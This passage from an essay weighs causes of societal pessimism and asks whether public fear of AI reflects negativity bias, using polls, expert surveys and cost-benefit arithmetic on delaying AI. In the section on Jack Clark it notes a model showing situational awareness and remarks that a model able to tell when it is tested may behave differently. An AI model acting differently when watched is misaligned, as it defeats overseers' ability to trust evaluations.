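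This hypothesis has an advantage over a general bias towards danger, because inequality, crowding and social media vary between countries and decades. It also makes testable predictions. For example, crowding and inequality should make people feel competitive, whereas a lack of greenery should make them tired and stressed but no more competitive. However, Yong and colleagues present a review without new data, and they acknowledge that researchers have rarely studied the two kinds of cause together.

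The account does not fully explain *societal* pessimism. Someone who feels surrounded by stronger rivals should worry first about their own prospects, yet people in rich countries tend to be more confident about themselves than about the nation. Distrust could explain this difference, since Yong and colleagues expect competition to make people cynical about others and about institutions. Singapore still fits the account poorly, because it is crowded, wealthy and highly connected, yet most of its people think the country is on the right track.

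### Parties and institutions

Edelman combines people's trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations into an index out of 100. In 2026 China scored 80 and India 74, while Germany scored 44, France 42 and Japan 38. Most of the countries where people are hopeful also have high trust. People who distrust their institutions might reasonably expect those institutions to handle the future badly.

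But trust and hope don't always move together. China's trust index rose by 3 points in the year that its hopeful share fell by 13, and Germany's also rose by 3 while its hopeful share fell by 6. In Nigeria, both rose. A loss of trust in institutions probably doesn't explain why people in China and Germany became less hopeful.

Party loyalty has a large effect on the answers. In Hungary in 2024, 57 per cent of people who didn't support the governing party thought children would be worse off, compared with 20 per cent of its supporters. In the United States, the share of Republicans satisfied with the way things were going rose from 24 per cent in early January 2017 to 49 per cent five weeks later, after Donald Trump's inauguration, while satisfaction among Democrats fell from 33 to 16 per cent. The country had hardly changed in five weeks, so many people were either judging it by who was in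 charge or using the question to show support for their party.

The national figure rose only from 28 to 30 per cent because the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Party control therefore explains who is dissatisfied at a given moment better than it explains why dissatisfied Americans have outnumbered satisfied ones for over two decades. National discontent also varies over time. In February 1998, 59 per cent of Americans were satisfied, and between 2023 and 2026 the share who expected a stronger economy by 2050 rose from 32 to 43 per cent.

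### Mistaken history and reasonable forecasts

A pessimistic forecast can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Advocates of the psychological explanation often treat pessimism as ignorance of progress, as if it were a belief about the past, which is already right or wrong.

In Research!America's *Why do you think today’s children in America will grow up worse off?*, people chose some reasons that can be checked against statistics and others that are mainly worries about the future. In 2026, 39 per cent chose increased crime. Whether crime has increased depends on the starting point, since American violent crime is higher than in the early 1960s but far lower than in the early 1990s. In 2024, when the list of options was different, 53 per cent chose war and terrorism and 46 per cent chose climate change and other environmental damage. Someone could have both of these worries while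 knowing exactly how far poverty has fallen.

Expectations about the climate also show that a forecast can be sound in general but doubtful in detail. Ipsos found that 78 per cent of people expected average global temperatures to rise in 2026. Climate scientists expect warming over several decades, but temperatures can easily fall from one year to the next.

A question that offers only "better" and "worse" also fails to show what people fear. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that incomes will be 20 per cent higher in a generation and a 10 per cent chance that a war will leave them 80 per cent lower. She thinks improvement is likely, and her average forecast is a 10 per cent rise (18 − 8). But if she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as in Kahneman and Tversky's estimate, the two possibilities cancel out (18 − 18). If she then tells a pollster that things will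 get worse, she is reporting a fear rather than a prediction, so a wrong answer would not show that her beliefs were wrong.

An informed person could defend either answer to whether children will be "financially worse off" than their parents, depending on what they count. If median wages keep growing at even 0.5 per cent a year, typical workers will earn slightly more than their parents did, but many will buy a home later or not at all if house prices keep rising faster than incomes.

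### How researchers could separate the explanations

The most useful study would follow the same people for years. Researchers would first measure how heavily each person weighs bad things against good, perhaps with a task like the one Fazio and colleagues used. The dot-probe task would be unsuitable because it doesn't reliably measure how biased each person is. Researchers would then repeatedly ask participants about the country and their own lives. If a negativity bias drives societal pessimism, the people with the strongest bias should lose the most hope after a recession or an alarming election, even when they follow the same news as everyone else.

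A Dutch panel survey has nearly the right questions. *Societal pessimism and trajectories of fertility expectations among Dutch non-parents* uses 15 of them, in which people compare the coming generation's living conditions, such as housing, careers and well-being, with today's. But members answer these questions only once, when they join the panel, so the answers can't show how anyone's outlook changes.

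To test whether house prices affect pessimism, researchers could compare renters and owners in towns where prices jumped with renters and owners in towns where they didn't. All of them would have the same inherited psychology and the same national news. If renters in the towns where prices jumped became more pessimistic than the other groups, that would be evidence that house prices matter.

It is easier to test whether ignorance of progress causes pessimism. Researchers could pay people for accurate estimates of past trends in crime, wages or poverty, then give the correct figures to a random half of them and ask everyone for forecasts a month later. If the people who learned the facts were just as gloomy as the others, their mistakes about the past were not the cause of their pessimism. Asking for probabilities would also help distinguish people who fear an unlikely war from those who expect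 steady decline.

Migrants offer another comparison. If people who moved from India to Germany came to share the German outlook within a few years, the cause would have to be something in German life, such as the news, politics or the economy. Researchers would also need to question them before they left, because people who emigrate may already be more pessimistic about their own country than those who stay.

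## Fear of AI as a test case

Artificial intelligence is the best current test of the claim that people fear abundance itself, because Diamandis and Kotler expect AI to produce so much of it. If they are right, many people fear something that will make them healthier and richer, and their fear comes more from evolution than from anything AI does.

### The case for calling it a bias

Diamandis and Kotler write that 78 per cent of companies use AI and have gained significantly from it, yet headlines focus on the threat to jobs, politics and human survival. They compare this with fears that video games will rot people's minds and that text messages will destroy their language skills. People were also once alarmed by the Walkman and by flight, but came to find both ordinary.

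Diamandis also blames Hollywood. In *The Next Big Pandemic*, Altucher recounts an interview in which Diamandis predicted a pandemic of fear, fed by dystopian stories such as *Terminator* and *Black Mirror*. A British study cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers some support for this. It found four hopeful and four pessimistic themes in stories about AI, but only two of the eight emphasised benefits over risks.

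*How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument. It concedes that the investor Marc Andreessen, who shares its optimism, could be accused of the opposite error of looking only at the benefits.

*The Real Fear Isn't AI*, from Diamandis's newsletter Metatrends, focuses instead on what people lose without AI. The world will be short of roughly 11 million health workers by 2030, and 273 million children and young people are out of school. AI can already help read retinal scans and flag cancers, and Diamandis expects it to tutor children who have no teacher. He writes that the loudest critics often live near decent hospitals and reliable schools, so they can wait without much harm.

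This argument is stronger, but it doesn't require a bias. If comfortable people lose little by being cautious, then under the cost rule they should take precautions at a lower probability of danger than a mother in Lagos should. They may be judging their own interests correctly while neglecting hers.

### Hope and worry in the same people

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common across 32 countries, and that many people feel both. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70 per cent felt worried about their potential risks. Those figures add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent of respondents must have been worried about the risks despite their enthusiasm about the benefits.

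In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

Ipsos finds more nervousness in Europe and North America, and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. This only partly fits Diamandis's point about comfortable critics, since Singapore is rich and its people are more excited than nervous. Trust in government may matter more. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that 81 per cent of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent of Americans, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* links American negativity to distrust and to a belief that the economy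 is "rigged for the rich and powerful". People can be pessimistic without overlooking abundance if they expect AI to create enormous wealth that others will keep.

The gap between personal and societal pessimism appears here too. Most Americans expect AI to harm the job market, but American workers are less likely than workers worldwide to expect it to replace their own jobs. Across the 30 countries in Ipsos's 2025 survey, only 11 per cent of respondents thought it very likely that AI would replace their job within five years. Both views can be right. If AI removed a tenth of all jobs, the labour market would be in serious trouble, but nine in ten workers would still have been right to expect to keep theirs.

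### What experts expect

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Area | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44 | 84 |
| School education | 24 | 61 |
| How people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| The economy | 21 | 69 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20 | 48 |
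| The environment | 20 | 36 |
| Criminal justice | 19 | 32 |
| News | 10 | 18 |
| Elections | 9 | 11 |
| Personal relationships | 7 | 22 |

The experts are more hopeful than the public in all ten areas, as Diamandis would predict if knowledge reduces fear. But the two groups rank the areas in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical orders). The public is also six times as likely to expect good from AI in medicine as in personal relationships, which would not happen if people feared AI indiscriminately. A general bias could still have lowered all the public's answers, but it can't explain their order.

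The public's worry about AI also doesn't seem to come from overestimating its power. Stanford HAI reports that the public expected generative AI to assist with 10 per cent of American work hours by 2030, while experts expected 18 per cent.

How much the experts' optimism should reassure anyone depends on who counts as an expert. Pew surveyed people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. People tend to enter a field because they think it is promising, and their incomes then depend on it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a later survey with a different sample, found that only 33 per cent of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56 per cent of Pew's experts. In that survey too, the public was less hopeful than the practitioners, with 10 per cent taking a favourable view.

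Some of the people building AI are openly afraid of it, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) gives reasons that come mostly from the technology itself rather than from films. One is that AI has kept improving as predicted by the scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Another is that a model Anthropic had released the month before showed many more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew that it was a tool. Clark compares seeing this to lying in a dark room where "the pile of clothes on the chair is beginning to move." Situational awareness matters for safety because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

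A sceptic can answer that Clark has biases too. A warning that a product is frighteningly capable also advertises it, and someone who thinks about a danger every day may overrate it. *Perception Gaps* cites an argument that talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) may come more from experts' discussions than from actual incidents. That is a fair point about where the worry comes from, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself, since a danger of that kind might produce no incidents until it was too late.

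### Why past panics don't settle the question

If evolution made people fear every powerful new technology, they would fear AI whether it was dangerous or harmless. Their fear would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence either way. Explaining the fear like this would not show that AI is safe, because the probability of danger would still depend on the other evidence.

Optimism about AI has causes too. Diamandis has a motive for optimism because he has founded more than 25 companies in AI and other fields, but that has no bearing on whether he is right.

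A list of false alarms is useful only alongside a count of the warnings that proved correct. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. Scientists objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, decades before governments began to remove it. Kotler and Diamandis give further examples when they describe a "dark side to abundance". They say that social media has polarised populations and contributed to a mental health crisis, and that abundant energy has released large amounts of carbon. They also write of "real fears" that AI and robotics will cause unemployment.

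Early aircraft killed many of the people who flew them, and flying became safe partly because investigators studied the crashes. Some warnings look false in hindsight only because people acted on them. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and governments later phased those gases out.

Even a complete list of past alarms about technology would not justify ignoring the next one. If 19 out of 20 had been false, and AI were a typical case, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that this alarm was true, which would justify a modest precaution against a serious harm. The list also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it.

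### What caution would have to achieve

The cost rule recommends a low threshold for precaution when a miss could be catastrophic, but how low depends on what the precaution achieves and what it costs. Nesse's rule was to respond when the expected harm, p × D, exceeds the cost of responding, R. If a precaution removes only a fraction e of the danger, it is worth taking when

p × e × D > R.

Suppose that if AI were delayed by a year, a million people would die whom new treatments would have saved. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that its probability without the delay is p, and that the delay would cut that probability by a tenth. The delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if p is above 1 million ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or about 0.13 per cent. If the delay would cut the probability by only a thousandth, p must be above 12.5 per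 cent.

Diamandis would add that AI might prevent other disasters, including pandemics. If the year's delay also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally deadly pandemic that AI would have stopped, R would rise from 1 million expected deaths to 9 million. With e back at a tenth, the threshold would be about 1.1 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Two people with the same attitude to danger could disagree about whether to slow AI down because one thinks a delay would give researchers time to make it safer and the other thinks it would achieve nothing. Diamandis's case against delay is an argument about R, and his opponents could accept or dispute it without either side having misjudged the present era.

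The rule also justifies only cautious action. In a 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41 per cent of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27 per cent said it would go too far. Someone in the larger group might think disaster is very unlikely and still want companies to test their products.

### Whether information changes people's minds

If fear of AI were mainly a bias, good news about AI should do little to reduce it. In a field experiment that comes close to testing this, researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers online to classify experts' comments. They randomly assigned the workers to read positive predictions about AI, negative predictions about AI, or comments about the fashion industry. Several days later, in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer, support for using algorithms in public policy had moved in the direction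 of the predictions workers had read, even when these contradicted their earlier views. Support for algorithms in public policy is narrower than a general feeling about AI, but these workers were open to persuasion in both directions.

A subtler bias would make bad news more persuasive than good news. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence about AI and others none. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among those who saw no sentence, 59 per cent among those who read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and 55 per cent among those who read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity. The bad news lowered support by three points, and the good news raised it by one. A negativity bias would produce this pattern, but the differences are small, and the end of humanity is a larger event than the solution of many problems. A fair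 test would need to match promises and warnings in size, which is a difficulty in research on negativity bias generally.

People can also become much more alarmed about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. The change could reflect reasonable learning or the effect of a persuasive speaker. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no matching event where a speaker argued that the risk was small.

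Another possibility is that people fear AI because it is new, in which case using it should reduce the fear. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested this in an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Those who used generative AI did not feel more at risk from it, and their attitudes towards it became more positive. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so wanting more protection does not seem to have depended on feeling more threatened.

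Longer experience with AI may not reduce fear of it. Young Americans use AI more often than their elders and have heard more about it, yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that their worry has grown and their excitement has fallen. They may be responding to headlines about jobs, or to what they have seen AI do at work and in class. Researchers could test these explanations by following new users for several years and recording what they read and what happens to their jobs.
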